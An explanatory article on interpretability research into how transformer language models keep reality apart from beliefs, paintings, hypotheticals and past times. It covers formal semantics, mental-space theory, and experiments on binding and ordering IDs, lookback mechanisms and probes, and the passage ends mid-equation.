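# How transformer language models keep beliefs, memories, hypotheticals and pictures apart from reality: the mechanistic evidence

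## What does it mean for a model to keep a belief or a picture apart from reality?

A short text can describe several situations at once, and the same object can have different properties in each. A text might say, "In reality the cup is red. In the painting it is green. Anna believes it is blue." These sentences do not contradict one another. A reader would say that the cup is red, that it is green in the painting, and that Anna thinks it is blue. Capable language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also answer such questions correctly. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model between the text and the answer. Here, researchers look for what links green to the painting and keeps it from being applied to the real cup.

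A context is a situation that a text sets up in this way. Linguists call it a mental space. Builders are the words that open a context other than reality, such as "in the painting" or "Anna believes". The base value is the cup's real colour according to the text, which is red here, and the alternative values are green and blue.

Much of the direct evidence comes from two preprints that one group at Tsinghua University and NYU Shanghai released in July 2026. The main study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), compares nine kinds of builder. Its companion, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), examines only belief, in more depth.

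Three right answers about one text would be weak evidence that a model keeps contexts apart. A model that always repeated the last colour it had read would answer blue every time, and would be right about Anna. Both studies therefore put the clauses in random order, so that a model has to find the right value for each question wherever it appears in the text. Keeping contexts apart here means being able to do this, and it does not require the model itself to believe anything. Philosophers have proposed conditions for calling an internal state a belief, including accuracy, coherence and use. In the companion study, Steele and colleagues make claims about which parts of the computation control which answers, and take no position on whether their models meet those conditions.

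Examples about colour make the contexts look more alike than they are. If Anna wants a blue cup, her belief that this one is blue gives her a reason to reach for it, whereas the painting gives nobody a reason to act. Linguists disagree about how fundamental such differences are, and the main study's two hypotheses come from that disagreement.

### Formal semantics: different contexts, different logics

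Formal semantics describes the meaning of a sentence by stating the conditions under which it is true. Its standard tool is the possible world, a complete way things could be. "The cup is red" is true at some worlds and false at others. A builder such as "Anna believes that" or "in the picture" changes which worlds we have to check.

The mainstream analysis of counterfactuals goes back to Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives a simple version, in which "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when, among the worlds where A holds, B holds in those most similar to ours. To judge "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", we consider the worlds where kangaroos have no tails but which otherwise differ least from ours, and check whether the kangaroos topple over there. "Possibly the cup is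 green" is true if the cup is green in just one suitable world. Tense changes the time but not the world, so "yesterday the cup was green" is about this world a day earlier.

Belief at first seems to fit the same scheme. Since Jaakko Hintikka's work of 1962, logicians have treated it as an operator over worlds. Write R for the relation that links a world w to every world compatible with what Anna believes at w. Then

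"Anna believes A" is true at w if and only if A is true at every world w₁ such that wRw₁.

If every world compatible with her beliefs has a blue cup, she believes that the cup is blue.

Two names for the same thing can normally be swapped without changing whether a sentence is true, but the swap can fail in a sentence about what someone believes. If Istanbul straddles two continents, so does Constantinople. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives a contrasting example from the Superman stories, treated as fact. Superman is Clark Kent, and Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly. Swapping the names gives "Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent can fly", which seems false because Lois doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. W. V. Quine called a position in a sentence where this swap fails "referentially opaque".

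Two names for the same individual can be swapped under "possibly" and "necessarily" without changing whether the sentence is true, but apparently not under "believes". On Saul Kripke's view, a proper name refers to the same individual in every possible world, so if Superman could have stayed on Krypton, Clark Kent could have too. Descriptions can't always be swapped this way. "The number of planets" refers to different numbers in different worlds, so replacing it with a numeral can turn a true claim about what is contingent into a false one.

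If both names pick out the same man at every world, then "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" are true at exactly the same worlds. Hintikka's formula defines belief only in terms of worlds, so it implies that Lois believes both sentences or neither, but she believes only the first. M. J. Cresswell introduced the word "hyperintensional" in 1975 for positions in a sentence where even logically equivalent expressions cannot replace one another. The word is now used more broadly, for positions where necessarily equivalent expressions cannot replace one another. Hintikka's formula also implies that Anna believes every logical consequence of what she believes. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem, including those nobody has proved.

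For these reasons the formal tradition tends to set belief apart from tense and possibility, but the boundary is disputed. Some philosophers hold that Lois does believe that Clark Kent can fly, and that the sentence only sounds false because of its wording. Others think that belief is not the only subject that is hyperintensional, meaning that it needs distinctions finer than possible worlds can supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conditionals and truth in fiction among the other candidates. It gives a much-discussed pair of sentences, one saying that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared, and the other that they would not have cared. Presumably only the second is true. But squaring the circle is impossible, so there are no possible worlds at which to check, and the Stalnaker-Lewis analysis makes both sentences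 true.

### Fauconnier: one operation for every context

In *Mental Spaces*, Gilles Fauconnier describes a mental space as a small and very partial structure that people build while they think and talk. It contains a few elements and some relations among them, whereas a possible world settles every fact. A space builder, such as the phrase "in the painting", opens a new space relative to an existing one, and connectors link elements to their counterparts across spaces. Information passes from the parent space to the new one by default, unless the text overrides it. If a text says that a red cup is green in the painting, the painted cup presumably still has a handle if the real one does, but the red does not carry over.

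The central rule is the Access Principle. If a connector F links element a in one space to element b in another, so that b = F(a), a speaker can pick out b by naming, describing or pointing to a. In "In the painting it is green", the word "it" refers back to the real cup, and the connector between an object and its image links that cup to the painted one. Fauconnier's book *Mental Spaces* (1994) gives the example "In that picture, Lisa is the girl with blue eyes", where Lisa's name picks out a painted figure who may look nothing like her. A description can also be false of the thing it picks out. In one of the article's examples, Achilles is chasing a tortoise, and the speaker adds, "Maybe the tortoise is really a hare." The animal in the "maybe" space is a hare, but the speaker can still call it "the tortoise" because that description fits its counterpart in the base space.

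The worked text contains an ambiguity of this sort, where the same wording allows two routes through the spaces. In "Anna believes it is blue", "it" most naturally refers to the real cup. But the previous sentence was about the painting, so "it" could also mean the painted cup, in which case Anna is wrong about the picture.

Fauconnier derives opacity from the same rule. Ursula has just met James Bond, who was introduced to her as Earl Grey, a wealthy tea importer, and she finds him handsome. The speaker's base space contains Bond, the top British spy, and Ursula's belief space contains his counterpart, Grey the tea importer. A speaker can pick out that counterpart in two ways. "Ursula thinks the tea importer is handsome" uses a description from Ursula's space, which philosophers call the de dicto or opaque reading. "Ursula thinks the top spy is handsome" uses a description from the speaker's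 space and follows the connector to the counterpart in hers, which gives the de re or transparent reading. Ursula would accept the first sentence and might well reject the second, though both report the same belief. On this account, swapping names appears to fail when the listener stays inside the believer's space and one of the names isn't in it.

Fauconnier maintains that the same double readings occur with films, past times and counterfactuals as with beliefs, because they result from the number of routes between spaces, whatever the spaces contain. He treats opacity as a general consequence of talking across contexts, while much of the formal tradition treats it as a peculiarity of verbs such as "think" and "hope".

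### From linguistic theory to expectations about a model

Neither theory was written with neural networks in mind. To get predictions from them, Steele and colleagues in effect assume that a system organised along formal-semantic lines would use different machinery for contexts that differ in their logic. The part of the model's internal state that controls the choice between reality and a painting would then have little influence on the choice between reality and a belief or between today and yesterday, and belief would differ most from the other contexts. If Fauconnier's theory describes the model better, the same part should control all of these choices, and belief should not stand out. The following table groups the main study's nine builders into the researchers' four classes and gives the standard formal treatment of each.

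| Class | Builders in the main study | Usual formal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude report | belief, reported speech | worlds compatible with what a person believes or says; names resist substitution |
| Modal | hypothetical ("if things were different"), "possibly" | nearest or accessible worlds |
| Temporal | past, yesterday | same world, earlier time |
| Fictional | painting, movie, dream | worlds that fit the picture or story |

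The added assumption is open to doubt. Hintikka's formula gives belief and necessity the same form and changes only the relation R, so a formal semanticist could reasonably expect one shared mechanism with a different setting for each builder. A model could also use shared machinery to look up a colour and separate machinery to draw conclusions. Finding green for the painting is much the same task as finding blue for Anna, and the logics differ only when someone swaps one name for another or reasons further from what a context contains.

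The study's questions about the colour of a cup or a house barely touch on those cases. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test opacity, since their texts contain neither two names for one thing nor a contrast between a speaker's description and a believer's. A test would need a case like this: the cup is Ben's wedding present, Anna does not know that, and she believes that the cup is blue. Does she believe that Ben's wedding present is blue? A model could answer every colour question in the study correctly and still answer questions like this one inconsistently. The study's finding that there is no special boundary around belief therefore concerns how the model marks the context "Anna believes", and leaves open how it handles names inside that context.

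A finding about a model also does not settle what English sentences mean. Lewis, in *General Semantics*, separated describing a language as an abstract system that pairs symbols with aspects of the world from describing the psychological and social facts that make a particular system the one a population uses. Formal semantics mostly does the former. The opacity of "believes" is a claim about which inferences preserve truth, and its correctness does not depend on the mechanism that produced the sentences. Fauconnier's theory is closer to the psychological side. The foreword to the 1994 edition of his book presents it as a theory of what the human mind can do, in contrast to the logicians' mathematical systems. Evidence about mechanisms is therefore at least the right type of evidence for it, but a transformer trained to predict text is not a human speaker and may have arrived at a single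 mechanism for different reasons, such as economy. The researchers make the same distinction and offer their result as evidence about a format inside language models.

### What "memory" covers here

The main study names memories alongside paintings, beliefs and hypotheticals as contexts that language can open. In English, though, saying that someone remembers something normally implies that it is true, unlike saying that they believe it. "Anna believes that the cup was green" leaves the colour open. "Anna remembers that the cup was green" normally commits the speaker to its having been green, and even "Anna does not remember that the cup was green" still suggests that it was. Linguists call such verbs factive. A speaker who doubts Anna's memory has to weaken the verb, for instance to "Anna seems to remember".

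The study's nine builders include no verb of remembering. The study uses "past" and "yesterday" instead, which place the description in the past without referring to anyone's mental state, so its result about memories is a result about tense. A sentence with "remembers" combines a person's mental state, a past time and the speaker's own commitment to the truth of what is remembered, and a model might treat that combination as a belief, as a past fact or as a separate category. A memory context is a past or remembered situation that the text describes. It is unrelated to the model's own storage, meaning either the facts it learned in training or the text it has read so far.

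### Inside a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-3B, the main study's principal model, has 36 layers and about three billion adjustable numbers.

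Each layer does two things at every token. Attention lets a token collect information from itself and from earlier tokens: for each of them the layer computes a weight, and it brings over a mixture in which the tokens with the highest weights count most. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own way of setting the weights. A small network, the feed-forward part, then processes what is present at that one token. Both add their output to the vector and do not replace it. Write h for the vector as it enters a layer, a for what attention contributes and m for the contribution of the feed-forward part. The vector that leaves the layer is

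h′ = h + a + m.

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it is the natural place to look for information passing between layers. At the last token of the text, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. If the text ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", a good model puts most of the probability on "blue".

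Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the sentence "In reality the cup is red", the vector at "red" may therefore carry information about the context "in reality", but it cannot carry information about a question that comes later. If the question comes at the end of the text, the model has to choose among red, green and blue at the question's tokens, using attention to retrieve information from earlier ones.

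A vector with thousands of entries can hold many pieces of information at once. Each piece can be stored in a single entry or as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many entries. A few directions together span a subspace, and the number of independent directions is its rank. If a model marks contexts in a "low-rank subspace", a few directions out of thousands are enough to mark them.

### Reading information out and showing that the model uses it

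Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read one piece of information, such as the cup's colour in the painting, from the vectors inside a model. If the probe succeeds on texts that were not in its training data, the vectors contain that information in an accessible form.

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two texts and copy part of the internal state from one run, the donor, into the other. They then check whether and how the answer changes. In the companion study's example, the model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and would answer "blue". When the researchers copy in one small part of the state from a text where the color is red, and change nothing else, the model answers "red".

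A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. The probe learns to find that information by itself, and it may pick up something that no later layer uses. In the main study, Steele and colleagues used texts about two objects, such as a cup and a bowl, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. They trained probes on the vector at the token that names one of the objects. The probes recovered that object's colours, but they recovered the other object's colours almost as well. Accuracy was only about 0.07 higher for the named object on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.09 higher on Pythia-2.8b. A probe at "cup" can therefore read the bowl's colours, even though the model does not need them to answer a question about the cup.

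Interventions on the same models support this worry. The researchers subtracted the average internal state for reality from the average for the alternative context, then added the resulting direction to the residual stream to try to push the model from one value to the other. This changed the answer in about 48 per cent of cases, within the range of 16 to 58 per cent produced by 20 random directions of the same strength. The average difference between the two contexts therefore gave no more control over the answer than a random direction did.

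Interchange needs the same comparison with a random baseline, because copying any material from another run disturbs the model. On Qwen2.5-3B, a swap along a single random direction changed the answer to the painting's colour in about 58 per cent of the test items. A swap is evidence only to the extent that it does better than this baseline, and the researchers clearly exceeded it only with Distributed Alignment Search, which learns from examples which subspace to copy.

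## How do models tie a property to the right object and the right believer?

Before researchers looked for markers of context, they studied the simpler problem of how models link a property to the right object, which they call binding. Given "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", a model has to track which colour goes with which object. Training can't supply the answer, since cups in general are no more likely to be blue than bowls are, so the model has to build the link in its residual stream as it processes the sentence. Binding might also be enough to keep contexts apart. A model that can link blue to the cup could perhaps link green to the painting in the same way, without any special marker for contexts.

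### Identifiers that link an object to its colour

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models attach a shared label, called a binding ID, to things that belong together. In the example, "cup" and "blue" would get one binding ID, and "bowl" and "green" would get another. When a question mentions the cup, the model would retrieve the colour with the same ID. The IDs don't depend on the particular objects or colours, so the first ID would be the same if the text began "The hat is red".

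On this account the vector at a colour word is a sum of two parts. For blue with the first identifier,

v(blue, 1) = f(blue) + b(1),

where f(blue) stands for the colour and b(1) for the identifier. Object words have a similar sum with identifier vectors of their own. Subtracting v(blue, 1) from v(blue, 2) cancels the colour and leaves b(2) − b(1), the difference between the two identifiers. If researchers add this difference at "blue" and subtract it at "green", they swap the identifiers and leave the colours where they are. The model should then answer that the cup is green and the bowl is blue.

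Feng and Steinhardt ran this test on LLaMA-30b, with texts that place, for example, one person in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference from 500 samples. Without intervention, the model chose correctly between the two answers at least 99 per cent of the time. After they swapped the identifiers on the countries, accuracy fell to 0 per cent for the first person and 3 per cent for the second, so the model was almost always giving the other person's answer. Swapping the identifiers on the people had the same effect. When they swapped both, the identifiers matched again and accuracy returned to 97 and 99 per cent. This recovery is hard to explain if the interventions were merely damaging the model, because a second damaging change would not undo the first. Intervening with random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97 per cent or above.

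The model might instead have been using each word's position in the text. To check, the researchers altered the position information the transformer uses for each token, so that the two people, or the two countries, in effect swapped places. The answers hardly changed for people but showed a small, gradual drift for countries, which the researchers attribute to a general preference for countries that come later.

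The identifiers also carried over between tasks. With three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the identifiers, reducing accuracy to about chance, and then put in vectors estimated from the same task or from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with vectors from the original task, 0.71 with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with vectors from a task using short biographies. Random vectors gave 0.31, where chance is 0.33. The researchers found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they examined in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the interventions worked better as the models grew. However, they also found a question-answering task that used a different mechanism.

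### The identifiers mostly record order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that the first identifier differs from the second mainly by the order in which things are mentioned. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M, and then asked about one of the boxes. They took the vectors at the box's letter in the question and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers, one direction sorted the boxes by their place in the list, which the researchers call the ordering ID.

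Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The model answered that Box Z contained the stone after one step, and the map after both two and three steps. The next three steps gave the string, the watch and the meat, which were the fifth, sixth and seventh objects. The model never answered with the coat, which was fourth. They explain the repeated map and the missing coat by saying that each ordering ID covers a range of positions along the direction, so a step of fixed size can fall short of the next range or jump over it. In the two-object example, one step would move the cup to the bowl's place in the order, and the model would answer green.

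An ordering ID represents an item's place in the order rather than its position in the text. When the researchers put filler phrases of varying length before the list, every box moved to a later token but kept its place in the order. The value along the direction tracked the order closely and was almost unrelated to the length of the filler.

In another control, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention the objects and boxes without putting any object in a box. The ordering values of the apple and Box E still corresponded almost as well as before. The researchers conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and carries little information about whether two things are related. Order is enough to answer questions about "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", because the first object has the first colour. A model could match first with first without separately binding the colour to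 the cup. The study examined vectors only in the question, so it doesn't show how the ordering IDs arise while the model reads the list.

### Longer lists need more than order

Matching by order works less well as lists grow. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed an interchange intervention in which three ways of finding the answer each lead to a different word. In their example's target text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copy the donor's last-token vector into the target run at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer.

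If that vector carries a place in the order, the model looks up the second person in the target text and answers jam. If it carries the name in the question, the model looks up Ann and answers ale. If it carries a pointer to the answer word itself, the model finds "pie" in the target and answers pie. The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The unaltered answer is tea, so each mechanism would change the answer in a different way.

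In lists of 20 items, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and many of the other answers were words from neighbouring places in the list. The model relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms there. A formula that combined all three mechanisms matched the model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in all nine models tested, which came from three families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

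A transformer needs something like the reflexive mechanism because of the order of the words. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find Tim, but "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text. The vector at "Tim" therefore can't contain anything about tea, so a later token has to hold a pointer back to the name. To show that this pointer is distinct from the answer, the researchers used a donor prompt whose answer, "cod", appeared nowhere in the target prompt. Copying the vector just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. Copying it one layer later did, because by then the vector contained the word itself.

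Order alone works best for the first and last items in a text, and a two-object text has no others. Results from such texts can show that a model uses order, but not that order would be enough in a long document.

An object can also have several properties. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, a single identifier for Jose is not enough to pick out which city answers a question. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found two indices in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, one for the person and one for the relation, such as birthplace or residence. Plotted along two directions, the vectors at the city names form a rough grid, with people along one side and relations along the other. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the vector at that word lay in its own cell of the grid, and fell as the researchers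 moved the vector away. When they shifted only the relation index in the question, the score for the original answer fell and the score for the next relation's answer rose. Disturbing a random subspace instead had little or no effect on accuracy.

Relations with similar meanings lay closer together, so this index reflects meaning as well as order. A grid that keeps Jose's birthplace apart from his residence might also keep contexts apart. It could separate the cup's colour in reality from its colour in the painting by treating "in the painting" as another relation. Dai and colleagues did not test this in their 2026 study, where "context" means subject matter, such as cities or occupations.

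### How a model looks up what a character believes

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) follows ordering IDs through a whole belief question. It uses a set of short stories called CausalToM, after "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt says that characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or can see. Bob therefore believes the bottle contains beer, but if the model is asked what he believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown". The model has to derive these beliefs from the events, whereas a sentence like "Anna believes it is blue" states a belief outright.

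The researchers chose three models that answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly, both with and without sentences saying who could see whom. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main one, scored 95 per cent without such sentences and 92 per cent with them. The others were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Many smaller models did badly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 35 per cent without the sentences and 9 per cent with them.

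The proposed mechanism is a lookback, which works rather like a cloakroom ticket. One half of the ticket stays with the coat and the guest keeps the other half. In the model, a piece of reference information ends up in two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information to be fetched, which the researchers call the payload. The other copy, the pointer, reaches a later token. Attention then matches the two. The weight that a later token t gives to an earlier token s grows with

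exp(q_t · k_s / √d),

where q_t is a vector computed from the later token, k_s one computed from the earlier token, and d the length of these vectors. The pointer contributes to q_t and the address to k_s. If they match, the product is large and attention brings the payload forward.

For the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, the steps are as follows.

1. Each character, object and drink gets an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
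2. The IDs of Carla and the cup travel to the token "coffee", where they form an address. Beside them is coffee's own ID, "second drink".
3. "Carla" and "cup" in the question lead the model to copy the same two IDs to the final token, where they form a pointer.
4. In the binding lookback, the pointer matches the address at "coffee" and brings back the ID "second drink". The word "coffee" has not yet arrived.
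5. In the answer lookback, "second drink" serves as a new pointer. It leads back to the same token and this time fetches the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested whether the model fetches an ID first and a word second. They took a story whose answer was coffee, the second drink. A donor story used new drinks and reversed the order of the characters and containers, so its answer was tea, the first drink. They then copied the vector at the final token from the donor run into the original run, one layer at a time. After layer 56, the answer became tea in all 80 test cases, as it should if the vector already contains the answer. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer became beer, which is the first drink in the original story but which neither run would have given by itself. At those layers the vector evidently held "first drink" rather than a particular drink.

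To test the address, the researchers used a donor story with the same two sentences in reverse order and exchanged the vectors at the drink words. The answer flipped to the other drink, most reliably between layers 33 and 38. In a third experiment, they changed the ordering IDs at the character and object words. When they let the model recompute everything that followed, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. When they froze the vectors at the drink words, only the pointer changed, and the answer switched to the other drink. The lookback account predicts both outcomes.

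| Information | Where it is | Layers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of character and object | character and object words in the story | 20–34 |
| The same IDs, with the ID of the drink | drink word | 33–38 |
| Ordering ID of the correct drink | final token | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | final token | after 56 |

### When one character can see another

Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his. Bob now has a belief about the cup too, and the right answer is coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this case, in which the model creates a visibility ID from the sentence about who can see whom. The model stores the ID's address in that sentence and its pointer at the later tokens of the question.

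To test this, the researchers took stories in which the character could not see the action, so that the answer was "unknown", and copied in vectors from stories in which the character could see it. Copying the vectors of the visibility sentence gave the character the missing belief, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the vectors of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Neither copy worked alone from layer 24 to layer 31, but copying both together worked from layer 10 onwards. A lookback would produce this gap, because if the researchers change only the address or only the pointer, the two no longer match and the model fetches nothing.

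The researchers are less certain what this lookback fetches. They suspect it is the ordering ID of the character being watched, which would lead the model to that character's drink. The effect weakened when they stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, which fits this idea. But with only two characters, they could not establish exactly what the payload represents.

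The main steps also appeared in the other two models. All three models could handle stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks when there were no visibility sentences, and interventions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct again gave evidence for the binding and answer lookbacks. None of the models consistently solved the three-character stories with visibility sentences, so it is unknown whether the visibility lookback extends to them.

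Llama-3-70B-Instruct also showed similar steps at similar layers on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about true and false beliefs. But the subspaces holding the information differed significantly between BigToM and CausalToM. The model seems to use much the same procedure on both datasets but store its pointers in different directions. A subspace that works on one kind of text may therefore fail on another even when the computation is similar, so a failed transfer between contexts is harder to interpret.

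The interventions used only stories that the models answered correctly, so they explain how capable models succeed but give little evidence about why other models fail. The smallest of the three models has about 14 billion parameters, while Steele and colleagues mainly studied a Qwen model with 3 billion.

### Reading beliefs from the model's activations

In 2024 Zhu, Zhang and Wang reported in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* that linear probes could recover from a model's activations whether a belief was true from a character's point of view, and also from that of an observer who knows everything in the story. When the researchers altered the activations along directions that the probes had found, the models' performance on belief questions changed substantially. The directions therefore affect the answers, but the result does not show how the model got from the events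 in the story to the belief. The lookback experiments address that question.

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), Bortoletto and colleagues probed models of different sizes, with and without fine-tuning, and found that larger models and fine-tuned models represented other people's beliefs better. Because a probe can succeed by memorising labels, they also used control tasks, which typically give the probe arbitrary labels to learn. If it does equally well on those, its success on beliefs may also come from memorisation. The researchers concluded that the belief representations had real structure, but that changes to the prompt could easily disrupt them. Targeted edits to the activations could also correct some wrong answers about beliefs. A prompt that makes a belief harder to decode may therefore weaken something the model uses, although an edit can correct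 an answer without restoring the process that normally produces it.

### What could mark the context itself?

CausalToM is a good test of whether a model can track who knows what, but no character in its stories has a false belief about what a container holds. If a bottle contains beer, Bob either believes it contains beer or has no belief about its contents. A model can answer by finding the drink linked to Bob and the bottle, then checking whether Bob was in a position to know about it. It never has to distinguish the bottle's real contents from something else Bob believes is in it.

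False-belief stories do create this conflict. In a BigToM story, someone might replace the oat milk in a jug with almond milk while the main character is away, so she still believes the jug holds oat milk. But the story mentions the oat milk first and the almond milk second, so a model could keep her belief apart from reality by order alone. The ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found in these stories don't show whether the model also marks one state as believed and the other as real.

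Some of these aids are missing when a text describes a red cup that is green in a painting. Both clauses are about the same cup, so the cup's ID can't select the colour, and there is no believer whose ID could. If the clauses come in random order, their order doesn't identify the real colour either. The model has to use the words "in the painting" to retrieve green in some other way. It might give the painting its own ordering ID, as it does Carla. It might treat the cup's colour in the painting as a separate relation, as in the grid of birthplaces and residences. Or it might use a general marker that separates reality from any alternative, whether a painting, a belief or a day in the past. None of the experiments on binding or lookbacks changed only the kind of context while keeping the object fixed, so they don't show which of these methods the model uses.

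## Does the model mark which context a value belongs to?

To study how a model chooses between two colours of the same object, researchers need texts that keep the object fixed and change only the context. Steele and colleagues built their main study on texts that give an object one colour in reality and another in a second context, then mention the object again without naming either context. Typically, one sentence makes the cup blue in reality, another makes it green in a painting, and the text ends with "Consider the cup." For other kinds of context, the sentence about the painting becomes, for example, "Anna believes the cup is green" or "If things were different, the cup would be green."

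The researchers drew the object, the two colours and the order of the clauses at random for each text, usually with 240 texts per condition. The objects are common nouns such as cup, cat and house, and the colours are blue, green, red and brown, so random guessing has an accuracy of 0.25. Blue cats are rare, so a model can't rely on what it learned about cats in training.

They ran the texts through three small open models from unrelated families: Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. They also released the Mental Spaces Corpus, a related set of texts that covers the same kinds of contexts but is not the exact data used in the study.

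### Both colours are readable at a later mention

In the first experiment, the researchers trained two probes at every layer on the vector at the last mention of the object, one to predict the real colour and the other to predict the alternative colour. They tested each probe on texts not used to train it. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy at the best layer was 0.96 for the colour in reality and 0.94 for the colour in the painting. Across the nine builders, the probes predicted the alternative colour with an accuracy of 0.89 to 0.95.

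A better baseline for these results is 0.5 rather than the chance level of 0.25. If the vector at "cup" recorded only that the text had mentioned blue and green, a probe could pick one of the two and be right half the time. The results of 0.96 and 0.94 are still far above 0.5, so the vector must also contain something about which colour goes with which context.

When the alternative clause came first, the probes still read its colour at 0.15 or more above chance for every builder, so they were not just reading the most recent colour. The earlier colour was often easier to read. With randomly shuffled labels, the probes fell to chance, so they had not simply memorised their training texts.

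These tests used one fixed sentence for each builder, so a probe might have learned something specific to that sentence. The researchers therefore wrote four wordings for each builder. Accuracy at the best layer fell to between 0.69 and 0.84 for the alternative colour and between 0.55 and 0.89 for the real one, while shuffled labels gave 0.25 to 0.27. The alternative colour could still be decoded, though less accurately. The lowest accuracy for the real colour, 0.55, is barely above the 0.5 that a probe could reach by detecting only which two colours had occurred.

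### The same direction works for other objects and properties

If the model marks contexts in a general way, the difference between reality and a painting should look similar for every object. To test this, Steele and colleagues used scenes with two objects, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in the painting, and a bowl that is red in reality and brown in the painting. They found the direction that separated painting from reality at the word "cup" and used it to classify the vectors at "bowl". Accuracy was between 0.88 and 1.00, about as good as for the cup. The model therefore seems to mark "in the painting" in a similar way for both objects.

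Another test used properties other than colour. Its texts gave a person or object a property such as wealth, height, hair or material, either in reality or in a movie. A direction learned on some properties distinguished the two contexts on others with an accuracy of 0.83 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.89 on Pythia-2.8b. For transfer between people and objects, the accuracies were 1.00 and 0.99.

These results rule out a direction that merely represents colours, but what it does represent is less clear. It could be a lingering trace of the word "movie" in the text, which would also be the same for height and for wealth. The test with four wordings doesn't settle this, because it measured how well probes could read the colours, not whether the direction itself carried over to new wordings.

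### The link fades with distance

The two-object scenes count against the idea that the model attaches a lasting tag to each colour, so that every later mention of the cup comes with "blue, in reality" and "green, in the painting". A probe at "cup" reads the bowl's colours almost as well as the cup's own. With neutral filler between the colour sentences and the last mention of the object, even the small advantage for the cup's own colours shrank to about zero within roughly 16 sentences.

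Yet the models can still use the link. When asked about two objects in two contexts, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right colour 85 per cent of the time. Pythia-2.8b was right only 45 per cent of the time, which is above chance for four colours but far from reliable. Qwen, at least, must have the information available when it needs it to answer a question, even though little of that information is specific to the object beforehand. The phrase "Consider the cup" doesn't require the colour, so the model may not have retrieved it yet.

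Steele and colleagues call the link "retrieval-shaped", meaning that the model rereads the colour from the original sentence when the colour is needed. This resembles the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in larger models. It also fits other research on how models represent a given task, where the task is readable throughout the text but active only at particular tokens. The plain-language summary by Steele and colleagues describes the model as filing each value with a tag, which suggests something more permanent than these experiments found.

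### Contexts share some directions but not all

To see how the model arranges different contexts, the researchers subtracted the average vector for reality from the average vector for each alternative context. This gave ten directions, one for each of the nine builders and one for an extra case that contrasts an actor in real life with the character in a show.

The ten directions had an effective rank of about 4 to 5 in all three models. Effective rank counts directions according to how much of the variation they account for. It would be 1 if the model treated every context simply as "not reality", because all ten directions would then be the same, and 10 if it treated each context as unrelated to the others. One shared direction accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation.

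The cosine of the angle between two directions also measures how much they share. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average cosine between the directions for different builders was 0.29 to 0.33 on Qwen and Pythia and 0.46 on Falcon3. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this overlap is real, but it is far below the 1 that a single universal marker would give.

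Some of the overlap could come from the subtraction. Write mᵢ for the average vector of context i and r for the average vector of reality. Each direction is then

vᵢ = mᵢ − r,

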